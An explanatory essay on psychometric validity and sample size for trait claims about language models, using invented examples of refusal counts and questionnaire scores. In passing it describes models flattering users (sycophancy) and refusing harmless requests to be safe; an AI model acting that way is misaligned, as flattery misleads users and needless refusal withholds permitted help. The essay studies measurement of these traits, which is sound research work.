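# Validating psychological traits in language models: rater agreement, single-subject constructs and sample size

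## What it means to measure a trait in a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. Since chat assistants came into wide use, researchers and developers have described these programs in terms of personality, calling one model "cautious", another "agreeable" and another "sycophantic", meaning that it tells users what they seem to want to hear. Many studies score models on such traits. Most of the tools for judging these scores come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measuring attributes nobody can observe directly. Researchers in that field have worked for more than a century on how to tell whether a score measures the attribute it is named after.

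Take the claim that model A is more cautious than model B. Suppose a researcher sends both models the same 200 borderline requests, about medication doses, lock-picking and the like, and counts refusals: 70 for A and 44 for B. The counts establish that A refused more of these requests. For them to support "more cautious", a good deal else has to be true:

- A second person who scored the same 400 answers would arrive at about the same counts. Answers that help halfway and add a warning make this less obvious than it sounds.
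- A fresh set of 200 borderline requests, or the same set next month, would put A ahead again.
- The refusals come from caution. A might also refuse because it misreads the requests, or because its developer has placed a separate filter in front of it.
- Other behaviour that people would call cautious points the same way, such as asking before deleting a file.
- "A" and "B" name the same kind of thing. If A ran with its developer's standing instructions and B ran without any, the comparison is lopsided.
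- Models in general differ in caution. Otherwise "more cautious" is only a longer way of writing "refused more of these".

Caution is a construct, an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. An operationalisation is the concrete procedure that turns the construct into a score, such as counting refusals. Researchers could also score the share of answers that carry a warning, or a model's average agreement with statements like "I avoid risks". The subject is whatever receives the score, here a model. A trait is a construct on which subjects differ stably across occasions and situations, so calling caution a trait is a stronger claim than calling it a construct. A model that refuses medical questions and then wipes a user's disk without asking has shown some cautious behaviour, but not a trait of caution.

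Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. If refusal counts across thirty models have a variance of 100, and repeated measurement shows that 20 of that is noise, the reliability is .80. High retest reliability is easy to achieve with a language model. With the randomness in its word choice switched off, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same question every time, so a retest looks almost perfect whatever the questions measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of the named construct. It is harder to establish, and high reliability is not enough to show it.

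### The network of predictions around a construct

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic statement of construct validity. An employer can check a test meant to predict job performance against actual job performance, but no comparable standard exists for "anxiety proneness", and a psychiatrist's rating of it may be no better an indicator than the test.

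They worked through an imaginary test X, which correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. It does if someone offers it as evidence that X measures anxiety proneness, because X might instead measure academic aspiration. More facts help to decide between the two readings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score highest on it and psychopathic personalities lowest. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which counts against the aspiration reading. Confidence in the anxiety reading grows the better the theory of anxiety predicts which correlations appear and which do not.

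Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws in which a construct occurs its nomological network. Some of those laws must involve things people can observe, and the steps from construct to observation must be public. A network for caution in language models might predict that a model with a high refusal count also asks for confirmation before irreversible steps, and that readers who do not know the count describe the model as careful. It should also predict that some things are largely unrelated, such as refusals and poor reading of long prompts. If refusals do track poor reading, the caution interpretation is as doubtful as the aspiration one.

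People can validate a test for each other only if they accept roughly the same network of claims about the trait. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault, and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Caution has the same problem. Some readers think it includes turning down harmless requests to be on the safe side. Others would call that an error and use the word only for good judgement about real danger. A study that doesn't specify which meaning it uses cannot validate its score for both groups.

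Validation of this kind also establishes validity only as a matter of degree. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives .16, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant part. The relevant part then seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range, but few papers on human beings get even that far. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the advice to quantify validity through networks of correlations like these, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Researchers who borrow a questionnaire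 from human psychology may thus have no guarantee of validity to carry over to models.

### Several traits, several methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this advice into a study design. They observed that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire score for caution may reflect caution, but it also reflects whatever affects answers to questionnaires in general. Researchers can't separate the two with one trait and one method, so Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods, as different from each other as possible, and reporting all the correlations.

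The correlations below come from an invented example in which sixty models each answer a questionnaire on caution and sycophancy, and human raters score both traits from transcripts of the models' conversations. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| | Caution, questionnaire | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Caution, raters | Sycophancy, raters |
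|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (.90) | | | |
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | .62 | (.88) | | |
| Caution, raters | .35 | .18 | (.80) | |
| Sycophancy, raters | .15 | .30 | .41 | (.78) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The .90, for example, is the correlation between two administrations of the caution questionnaire, or between its two halves. The .35 is the correlation between caution measured by questionnaire and caution measured by raters, and the .30 is the same correlation for sycophancy. These two values are the convergent evidence (same trait, different methods) and must be clearly above zero. The .18 and .15 are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They should reflect only a real relation between the traits or some overlap between the methods, so .35 and .30 should be higher, and they are. Campbell and Fiske remark that this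 requirement seems too obvious to state, yet published tests often fail it.

Caution and sycophancy correlate at .62 when both are measured by the questionnaire, far higher than the .35 between the two measures of caution. Since the two traits correlate at only .15 to .18 when each is measured by a different method, most of the .62 probably comes from the questionnaire itself. Perhaps some models agree with almost any statement put to them. The raters' scores have the same problem to a lesser degree, with a correlation of .41 between the traits. A researcher who had used only the questionnaire would have seen excellent reliability for both traits and an apparent finding that cautious models are sycophantic.

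Campbell and Fiske had one more criterion, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern across methods, but it isn't much use with fewer than three traits. The gap between .30 and .18 could easily be chance with sixty models, since Campbell and Fiske considered the sampling error appreciable even in a study with 124 people.

The real matrices they collected from the literature were mostly discouraging. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peers' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, but only .10 to .16 with word-association tests of the same traits. In another study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated .64 when both were measured by interview. But attitude to the boss in the interview correlated −.10 with attitude to the boss on a checklist, so the .64 is weaker evidence for a general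 attitude to authority than it appears.

The design also puts reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Asking a model the same question in slightly different words therefore mainly tests reliability, no matter how many rewordings are used.

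### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations like the one above, usually a much larger one, and looks for a few underlying dimensions, called factors, that could explain it. Suppose that across many models, refusing, hedging and asking for confirmation are correlated, while flattery and giving in to pushback form a second cluster. Two factors then capture most of the information in the five scores. A loading measures how strongly a score is related to a factor. With a single factor, it is the correlation between the two. If refusing has a loading of .8 and hedging one of .7, the factor accounts for a correlation of .8 × .7 = .56 between them, and for .8² = 64 per cent of the variance in refusing.

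Factor analysis produces factors, but researchers have to name them. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who tries seven tests of intelligence. Four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, load on one large factor, and he decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to load on the same factor, so he has to abandon that interpretation. Labelling a factor "caution" is also a hypothesis, and it may need to be revised if an item that seems unrelated to caution loads on that factor.

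High internal consistency (how strongly the items of one scale correlate with each other, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha) supports a trait reading only where the theory of the trait calls for it. Cronbach and Meehl write, "High internal consistency may lower validity." For example, twenty rewordings of "I avoid risks" will have very high internal consistency but cover only a small part of what caution means.

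Factors of this kind also exist only where subjects differ, and a single model provides no differences between models to correlate. Researchers can correlate its answers across runs, but this describes how that one model fluctuates, and models may differ from each other along quite different dimensions.

### What a score can mean, and two ways to lose it

By the 1990s, psychologists distinguished content, predictive, concurrent and construct validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick combined them into a single concept. He argued that validity is a property of the interpretation of a score, not the test itself. The number of times a model refuses requests can therefore be a valid measure of how often a product will turn customers away, but a poor measure of caution.

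Messick distinguishes six aspects of the evidence. The content aspect is whether the tasks cover the construct. A caution test made up of 200 requests about medication doses, locks and similar topics would leave out investment advice and file deletion. The substantive aspect calls for evidence that respondents arrive at their answers by the process the theory supposes. For caution, this would mean some sign that a model refuses because of the risk in a request, and not because of a single alarming word. The structural aspect is whether the scoring matches the construct. If caution is two separate things, a single total score misdescribes it. Generalisability is whether the interpretation carries over to other tasks, settings, occasions, groups and raters. The external aspect includes Campbell and Fiske's convergent and discriminant correlations. The consequential aspect covers what follows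 from using the scores, for instance if buyers avoid a model because of a "reckless" label that reflects a defect in the test.

The two ways Messick says a measure can go wrong are perhaps more useful in daily work than the six aspects. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow, as a bare refusal count is. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the trait affects the scores. He expects both in every assessment. One of his examples of irrelevant variance is test material that some respondents already know well. The same problem arises with models whose training text included a published test, and the test's developers may be unable to tell which models those are.

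### Whether the attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that theories of validity had drifted away from a simple idea: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. This definition doesn't include correlations with other attributes. On their view, validation research should study how the attribute affects the scores.

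This disagreement matters for language models. If careful companies separately train their models to refuse dangerous requests, to hedge, and to ask before deleting files, while careless companies do none of this, the three behaviours will correlate across models. A factor analysis will find a caution factor, and much of the network that Cronbach and Meehl asked for will be in place. Yet the correlation could come entirely from differences in the companies' diligence, with nothing inside any model that produces all three behaviours. In that case, the scores would not measure caution in the models under the causal definition, because the models would have no such attribute.

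A defender of the network view can answer that the network was too small, and that it should have included a prediction that tells the two stories apart. Train a model on refusals alone and see whether its hedging and its confirmations change too. That is a fair answer, and the same experiment would satisfy much of the causal demand. (It still shows only what one attribute can do inside one model. That the same attribute explains why A and B differ is a further claim.)

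How much evidence a claim about a trait needs depends on the claim's purpose. A buyer who wants to know which of two assistants will turn away more customers can use a score that predicts this well, whether or not it measures a real trait. Someone who writes that a model refused *because* it is cautious is making a causal claim and needs the kind of evidence that Borsboom and colleagues demand.

### Self-reports, ratings and records

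Evidence about a trait in a language model can come from self-reports, ratings or records of behaviour. A self-report is what the model outputs about itself in response to a questionnaire. Ratings come from people who use the model or read its outputs, or from an LLM judge, which is a second language model that scores the first one's outputs. Records of behaviour are counts and logs of what the model did, such as refusing requests, deleting files or changing its answers after a user objected.

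Self-ratings and ratings by others both have weaknesses that were familiar long before language models. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed an assessment in which trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits and were also rated by their teammates and the assessment staff. For the four traits with the most convincing results, the correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings ran from .31 to .46. Even among these, self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of talkativeness (.48) than with their ratings of assertiveness. The self-ratings also clustered at the favourable end of the scale. Staff and teammates agreed better with each other, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own.

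A similar case arises in work on models when human raters read the same 200 transcripts that a program uses to count refusals. A high correlation between the ratings and the counts shows that the two ways of scoring those transcripts agree, but not that the model is cautious in other situations. Two methods are independent only if they use different material as well as different scorers.

A person who answers "I avoid risks" can at least draw on a history of taking or avoiding them, whereas a model may produce the same sentence because assistants often write it. Whether the model's answers are related to its behavior has to be tested with evidence beyond the questionnaire.

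### What counts as one subject

In studies of people, each person is one subject, but in studies of language models at least five things could count as the subject. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed until someone retrains the model. A deployed version is those weights together with the developer's default instructions, filters and settings on a given date. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes a conversation, and the same weights can run under thousands of them. A persona is a character that the model plays, with or without a prompt to do so. A run is one generated answer or conversation.

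Any of these is compatible with validity theory in principle, as long as the choice fits the claim being made. Messick allows scores to describe groups, situations, objects and institutions as well as persons.

| Claim | Subject | What the study has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "A's weights make for more caution than B's" | Weights | Test both under the same varied set of system prompts and average over them |
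| "Company X's assistant is more cautious than company Y's" | Deployed version | Keep each product's defaults and record the date |
| "This instruction makes A more cautious" | Weights, with the prompt as a treatment | Compare A with and without the instruction; to generalise, repeat with other models |
| "The nurse persona is more cautious than the trader persona" | Persona | Put both personas on several different models |
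| "The model was cautious in this conversation" | Run | Score the conversation; no trait follows |
| "Caution is a trait on which language models differ" | Weights | Measure many models from separate developers |

Much confusion comes from measuring at one level and drawing conclusions at another. In the invented example, A refused 35 per cent of requests and B refused 22 per cent. Suppose A's rate varies from 15 to 60 per cent depending on the system prompt. The 13-point gap between the models is then much smaller than A's own 45-point range, and the ranking may hold only for the default prompts. Cronbach and Meehl recognised the same problem in people, who answer a test differently when told to be truthful than when told to impress an employer. The more a temporary influence like this changes the scores, the less we can learn from them about anyone's typical behaviour.

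Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Running models A and B ten thousand times each will give two refusal rates with tiny margins of error, but the number of subjects is still two. The extra runs make the comparison between A and B more precise without adding evidence about language models in general, since A and B differ in many ways and any of them might explain the difference in refusal rates. Ten models from one developer are not ten independent subjects either, because they are likely to share training data and methods, and sometimes weights.

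### Three conditions

Most disputes over trait claims about language models concern whether raters agree, whether the measure was developed from a single subject, and whether data from enough independent subjects support it.

Agreement between raters comes first because many scores begin with someone judging whether an answer is a refusal or flattery. If two people classify the same answer differently, the score depends on who read it. Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same ratings. Agreement also doesn't prove validity, since raters can share a mistake.

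A measure built around one subject is harder to spot. A researcher who spends weeks with a model that often refuses may come to equate caution with refusing. A model that shows caution by asking what the user intends would then score near zero. A measure with a narrow origin can still be valid more broadly. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire scale derived from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found raised scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone and among school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. These results supported a broader interpretation of the scale because they came from people outside the original group. A measure of caution derived from one model likewise needs supporting evidence from other models.

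The number of independent subjects limits how general the conclusion can be. Two models are enough to support the claim "A refuses more than B", but the claim "caution is a trait of language models" requires enough separate models to estimate correlations across them. The number needed depends on the size of the correlations and on how closely the models are related.

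## How many models a trait claim needs

The usual advice to use "hundreds of subjects" comes from research on people, partly from old rules for factor analysis and partly from a 2013 simulation of how correlations stabilize as a sample grows. It has little support as a fixed rule, because 60 subjects are enough under some conditions and 400 are too few under others. For language models, the number needed also depends on how closely related they are, since a hundred related models may provide no more information than thirty unrelated ones.

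### Where "hundreds" comes from

MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) reviewed existing recommendations in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*. Gorsuch recommended at least 100 subjects, Guilford 200 and Cattell 250. Comrey and Lee rated a sample of 100 as poor, 200 as fair, 300 as good, 500 as very good and 1,000 or more as excellent. Other rules set a ratio of subjects to items, ranging from 3 to 10. MacCallum and colleagues found little explicit evidence for any of these figures, most of which seemed to rest on their supporters' experience.

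They then tested whether a fixed minimum sample size makes sense. They built nine artificial populations with known factors and drew 100 samples from each population at each of four sizes: 60, 100, 200 and 400 subjects. They then checked how closely the factors in each sample matched the true ones. The populations differed in the number of items per factor and in communality, which is the share of an item's variance that the common factors explain.

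Communality mattered far more than sample size. With three factors and communalities of .6 to .8, 60 subjects recovered the factors well. With seven factors spread over twenty items and communalities of .2 to .4, only 4 per cent of the samples of 60 gave a usable solution at all, and even 400 subjects were not enough for good recovery. MacCallum and colleagues drew rough guidance from this:

- If all communalities are above about .6, a sample well below 100 can be enough.
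- Around .5, with several good items per factor, it takes 100 to 200.
- Below .5, with few factors and six or seven items for each, it takes well over 100.
- Below .5, with few factors and only three or four items for each, it takes at least 300.
- Below .5, with many weak factors, it takes well over 500.

They add that large, mixed batteries of test items tend to have low communalities. Comrey and Lee's scale is therefore about right for a long questionnaire with noisy items, but much too strict for a short set of clean measures. Preacher and MacCallum also reject general rules for a minimum sample size, in their case for behaviour genetics, where samples are small but communalities are high. De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, studied samples below 50, which researchers usually treat as the absolute minimum. Their simulations show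 that smaller samples can work if loadings are high and there are few factors and many items.

Data from models might well be of this favourable kind. A researcher can put each item to a model thirty times and average the answers, which removes most of the noise and raises communalities. But items also correlate highly when the sample contains clusters of near-identical models, or when some models agree with every statement. The factors are then easy to recover but are not traits. The simulations by MacCallum and colleagues also favoured small samples by always starting the analysis from the correct number of factors, which a researcher with real data has to estimate.

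### Detecting a correlation and estimating it

The figure of 250 comes from Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* They simulated populations with a known correlation, increased samples from 20 to 1,000 subjects one at a time, and recalculated the correlation at each step. For each of 100,000 sequences, they recorded the sample size after which the estimate stayed within .10 of the true value. They took .21 as the typical correlation in personality and social psychology, and for a correlation of about that size, 80 per cent of the sequences had reached that point by 238 subjects. In one of their own datasets, the correlation fell from .69 with the first 20 participants to .26 with 274.

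Schönbrodt and Perugini meant to measure the .10 on a transformed scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their original code left it on the plain scale of correlations. With the corrected code, *corEvol*, any correlation needs about 260 subjects on the transformed scale. On the plain scale, which they now prefer, the figures are practically the same as those published. So the rule still holds for small correlations. Correcting correlations for measurement error makes them less stable, and *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) gives a figure of nearly 490 subjects for them.

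A researcher who only wants to know whether a correlation differs from zero needs fewer subjects. The standard approximation is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3

Here artanh r is Fisher's transformation of the correlation, which has a nearly constant standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a true correlation of size r in 80 per cent of studies. The two values add up to 2.8. For r = .40, artanh r is .424, so the required sample size is (2.8/.424)² + 3, or about 47.

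| True correlation | Models to detect it with 80% power | Models until the estimate stays within .10 | Models until it stays within .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 194 | 238 | 57 |
| .30 | 85 | 212 | 51 |
| .40 | 47 | 181 | 43 |
| .50 | 29 | 143 | 34 |

The last two columns are Schönbrodt and Perugini's published figures at 80 per cent confidence. "Hundreds" of models is the right order of magnitude for estimating a correlation to within .10 or for detecting a small one. Fifty are enough to detect a correlation of .40 if the models are independent.

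Many studies of models have fewer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared the answers of 25 models to a questionnaire with human ratings of their behaviour, and he notes himself that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50. With 25 independent models, the 95 per cent interval around an observed .40 runs from .01 to .69. The data are then compatible with no relation worth mentioning and with a very strong one. (Contreras's own interval for a correlation of .40, which he obtained by resampling his models, is wider still, from −.18 to .70.)

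In small samples, the correlations that reach significance also tend to be too large. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true value is .20, every significant positive correlation will be roughly double that or more. A reader who sees only the significant correlations from several small studies will therefore overestimate how closely the traits are related.

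Campbell and Fiske's test of discriminant validity requires even more models, because it involves checking whether one correlation is larger than another. Distinguishing a correlation of .40 from one of .20 with 80 per cent power takes about 325 models for each correlation if the two come from separate samples. Correlations from the same models share some of their error, so the number needed is usually lower, but 25 or 60 models will rarely be enough.

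### 25 models and 240 items

Contreras's factor analysis uses 25 models and 240 items, about one model for every ten items. Under Everitt's rule, it would need 2,400 models. MacCallum and colleagues showed that the ratio alone proves little, but having fewer models than items has a consequence that better items cannot remove.

If only two models answer the questionnaire, a plot of any item against another has two points, which always lie on a straight line. Every correlation is therefore +1 or −1 (unless the models tie), and a single dimension explains all the correlations. Each additional model can add at most one more dimension. With 25 models, the 240 items produce 28,680 correlations, but at most 24 dimensions account for all of them, so the correlation matrix has a rank of at most 24. The limit is one less than the number of models because correlations use each model's deviation from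 the average, and once 24 deviations are known, the last one follows.

A matrix of this kind has no inverse, and some methods of factor analysis need one, including maximum likelihood, which MacCallum and colleagues used. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the inverse, but it has 80 models and splits its 79 features between two analyses. Contreras chose a least-squares method that doesn't need the inverse, so his analysis produces a solution.

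A factor in that solution is hard to tell from noise. If the 25 models answered every item at random, the five largest dimensions would still account for at least 21 per cent of the variance, even though no trait exists. This is because each standardised item contributes one unit of variance, and the 240 units are spread over only 24 dimensions, an average of ten each. About 1,400 pairs of items would have a correlation of at least .40, positive or negative. A common rule of thumb is to keep every dimension that accounts for more than one unit of variance, and practically all 24 would qualify.

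Strong factors can still stand out from such a background. To show that his do, Contreras split each model's thirty runs into two halves, which gave nearly identical factors. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so a chance resemblance between, say, four of them would appear in both. The better test was to repeat the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time. Most items stayed with their factor, but the verbosity factor changed a great deal without the four models from OpenAI (the congruence fell to .61).

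### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Contreras collected 258,097 answers but still had only 25 subjects. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication to count repeated observations of one unit as separate units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating a model's answers as participants makes confidence intervals too narrow.

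Repeated runs can still reduce the number of models needed. Suppose single answers are so noisy that scores on two traits each have a reliability of .50. A true correlation of .40 between the traits then shows up as .20, and detecting it takes 194 models. Averaging thirty runs per model raises the reliability to .97, and about 50 models are enough. More runs can't reduce the number below 47, because detecting a correlation of .40 takes that many models even with perfect measurement.

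The same applies to an estimate of the average model. If models differ with a variance of 1, and single answers scatter around each model's own level with a variance of 1, the overall mean has a variance of (1 + 1/k)/M for M models with k runs each. This is .041 for 25 models with 30 runs each and .040 for 50 models with one run each, so 50 answers from 50 models give a slightly more precise estimate than 750 answers from 25 models.

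The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge that rates one answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most consistent model, going from ten to twenty ratings raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123. If ratings correlate at ρ, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ratings, however many the model gives.

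Contreras's main analysis has a row for every run, but he weights the rows so that each model counts once and the sample size stays at 25. The extra rows raise the rank of the matrix above 24, but the added dimensions contain only noise. This is because he put each item to the model in a fresh conversation, so chance variation in one answer is unrelated to chance variation in another.

### Models that are related

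Runs of one model are an extreme case of dependence, and models from one family are a milder case. Survey researchers account for this dependence with a formula called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, credits to Kish. The formula is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike members of the same cluster are than members of different clusters. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect.

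*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, shows how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers in clusters of 20. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was only .258, but the design effect was 1 + 19 × .258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones.

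Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a personality questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, an average of 4.98 per family. If scores within a family correlate at ρ = .50, the design effect is 1 + 3.98 × .50 = 2.99, so the 244 models provide about as much information as 82 independent ones. The .50 is an assumption, so the table also shows other values. The design effect is smaller for a correlation between two traits, because ρ is replaced by roughly the product of the two traits' within-family correlations, here .50 × .50 = .25.

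| Correlation within families, both traits | Effective models for an average score | Effective models for a correlation between traits | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 | 244 | .18 |
| .20 | 136 | 210 | .19 |
| .50 | 82 | 122 | .25 |
| .80 | 58 | 69 | .33 |
| 1 | 49 | 49 | .39 |

These figures assume families of equal size. If ten families had 20 models each and the remaining 39 families shared 44 models, the 82 would fall to about 28 for a plain average. Giving less weight to each model from a large family would raise it to about 60.

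Standard errors that allow for clustering also need enough clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 models, each counted as a cluster, tests meant to have a 5 per cent false-positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. The study by Zierahn and colleagues roughly meets the minimum with 49 families, but Contreras's 25 models fall short because they come from only 17 developers.

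Research on similarity between models has mostly examined their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 349 models from one leaderboard and 71 from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in the larger set and 60 per cent in the smaller one, at least about twice the baseline rate. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often, up to 97 per cent of the time for two versions of Llama. More accurate models also agreed more often, regardless of who had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

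Models from different families sometimes make such similar errors that the family boundary is hard to detect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three developers. Their errors correlated at .77 on average, compared with .1 to .3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that, among about 15 small models estimating unknown quantities, pairs from the same family were not distinguishably closer than other pairs. In a very small comparison in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

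*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) found the opposite. For each model, it ranked adjectives by how strongly they change the output when added to the prompt. The rankings for models from different families were almost unrelated, while those for two OpenAI models correlated at .44.

None of these studies measured caution or sycophancy, so they can't supply ρ for a trait. Errors correlate partly because some questions are hard for every model, whereas ρ concerns whether sibling models have closer trait scores than unrelated ones. The studies do suggest that the similarity between siblings depends on the attribute, so researchers with several models per family should estimate ρ from their own scores, separately for each trait. The design effect also doesn't account for anything that all models share. If every model flatters its users because they all learned from similar text and feedback,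 the flattery is part of the overall average, and adding more models of the same kind won't reveal it.

### Which population the models come from

Researchers can't sample language models at random the way a pollster samples voters from an electoral register, because no comparable list of models exists and it isn't obvious what should be on one. Two studies instead selected models in sensible but non-random ways. Contreras picked his 25 models to cover different sizes, countries and designs. Zhao and colleagues left out task-specific fine-tunes (models trained further for one job) and unfinished versions, because these fell outside their "target population".

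The choice of which models to count can change the result. Suppose a popular recipe for fine-tuning open models makes them less cautious and more sycophantic. The two traits will be negatively correlated in a sample that counts every downloadable model once, but they may be unrelated among the dozen assistants that most people use. Both results can be correct, so a paper that reports "the correlation between caution and sycophancy in language models" has to specify which models the correlation covers.

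A researcher who cares only about those dozen assistants can test them all, which leaves no sampling error from the choice of models. The results apply only to those twelve, not to next year's releases, which no current sample can include.

Studies can include hundreds of models, as the samples of 244 and 349 show, but hundreds of independent models are much harder to obtain. With 49 families and a within-family correlation of .50, the effective sample size for an average score cannot exceed 49/.50 = 98, however many models a study adds from those families. For a correlation between two traits, the limit is 196, barely enough to detect a correlation of .20. Raising these limits requires new families, and their number depends on how many organisations train their own models.

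### Claims that need many models and claims that do not

Claims about factors or correlations between traits need large samples, and so do norms. For example, saying that a model is more cautious than 80 per cent of models requires knowing the distribution of scores across models. With 25 independent models, the standard error of that 80 per cent is 8 percentage points, and with 200 it is still about 3.

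A claim that two named models differ requires testing only those two. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few models to treat the results as descriptions of the models tested, and to generalise over items from a defined population instead of over models. The relevant sample is then the set of requests.

In the invented example of models A and B, A refused 70 of 200 borderline requests and B refused 44, a difference of 13 percentage points. If each model had received its own 200 requests, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 22 points. Giving both models the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because neither can happen to get more of the requests that both would refuse. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its four models, which all answered the same prompts.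 If A and B both refused 34 of the requests, A alone refused 36 and B alone refused 10, the interval narrows to between 7 and 19 points. Using four times as many requests would halve its width, but testing more models would not change it.

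## Traits defined from a single subject

Testing two models on more requests makes the comparison more precise, but it cannot fix a measure that suits only one of them. Suppose a researcher who knows only model A, which usually refuses risky requests, builds a caution scale that counts refusals. She then gives 100 new risky requests to A and two other models. The numbers are invented, and each answer is counted under only one heading.

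| Model | Refuses | Helps with a warning | Asks a clarifying question | All cautious answers | Score on the refusal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50 | 5 |

A scores eight times as high as B and C, although each model gave 50 cautious answers. The scale misses 10 of these for A and 45 each for B and C. If the researcher checks her scale only against A's transcripts, she will think it fairly accurate.

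Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem. Two people could read all 300 answers and agree on every refusal, and the scores would still be 40, 5 and 5, because the mistake is in what the researcher asked them to count. A colleague who had started from B would have counted warnings and found B the most cautious, and someone who had started from C would have ranked C first.

One possible repair is to add the three columns, which gives each model 50. This assumes that a warning shows as much caution as a refusal, and that there are no other ways of being cautious, such as offering a safer version of what the user wanted. The researcher can't test either assumption by studying A for longer.

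### Where the single subject comes in

One subject can shape a general measure in at least four ways:

- A researcher writes the items or scoring rules from one model's behaviour, as in the refusal scale.
- One researcher, or one language model, writes the description of the trait and the rubric for scoring it.
- A research team extracts a direction for the trait from one model's internal activations and treats it as the trait itself.
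- An author compiles a catalogue of cases in which one agent supplies a large share of the entries.

A trait defined from a single model needs a different remedy from one defined by a single author. Testing more models can show that items written from model A don't fit model B. It helps much less with a single author's rubric, because the same narrow idea of caution then affects every model's score. Having a second author write a rubric independently would help with that problem, but not with a direction that exists only in model A.

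### What one subject leaves unknown

The statistical trouble is easiest to see if we write a model's score on one occasion as

score = μ + b + e

where μ is the average over all models, b is this model's distance from that average, and e is the chance variation of the occasion. Testing A on more occasions averages out e and leaves μ + b, and nothing in A's data splits that sum. If A refuses 40 risky requests in 100 in the long run, the average model might also refuse 40, or it might refuse 10 and A might be extreme. One model also gives no estimate of the variance of b, since the usual formula divides by the number of models minus one, which here is zero.

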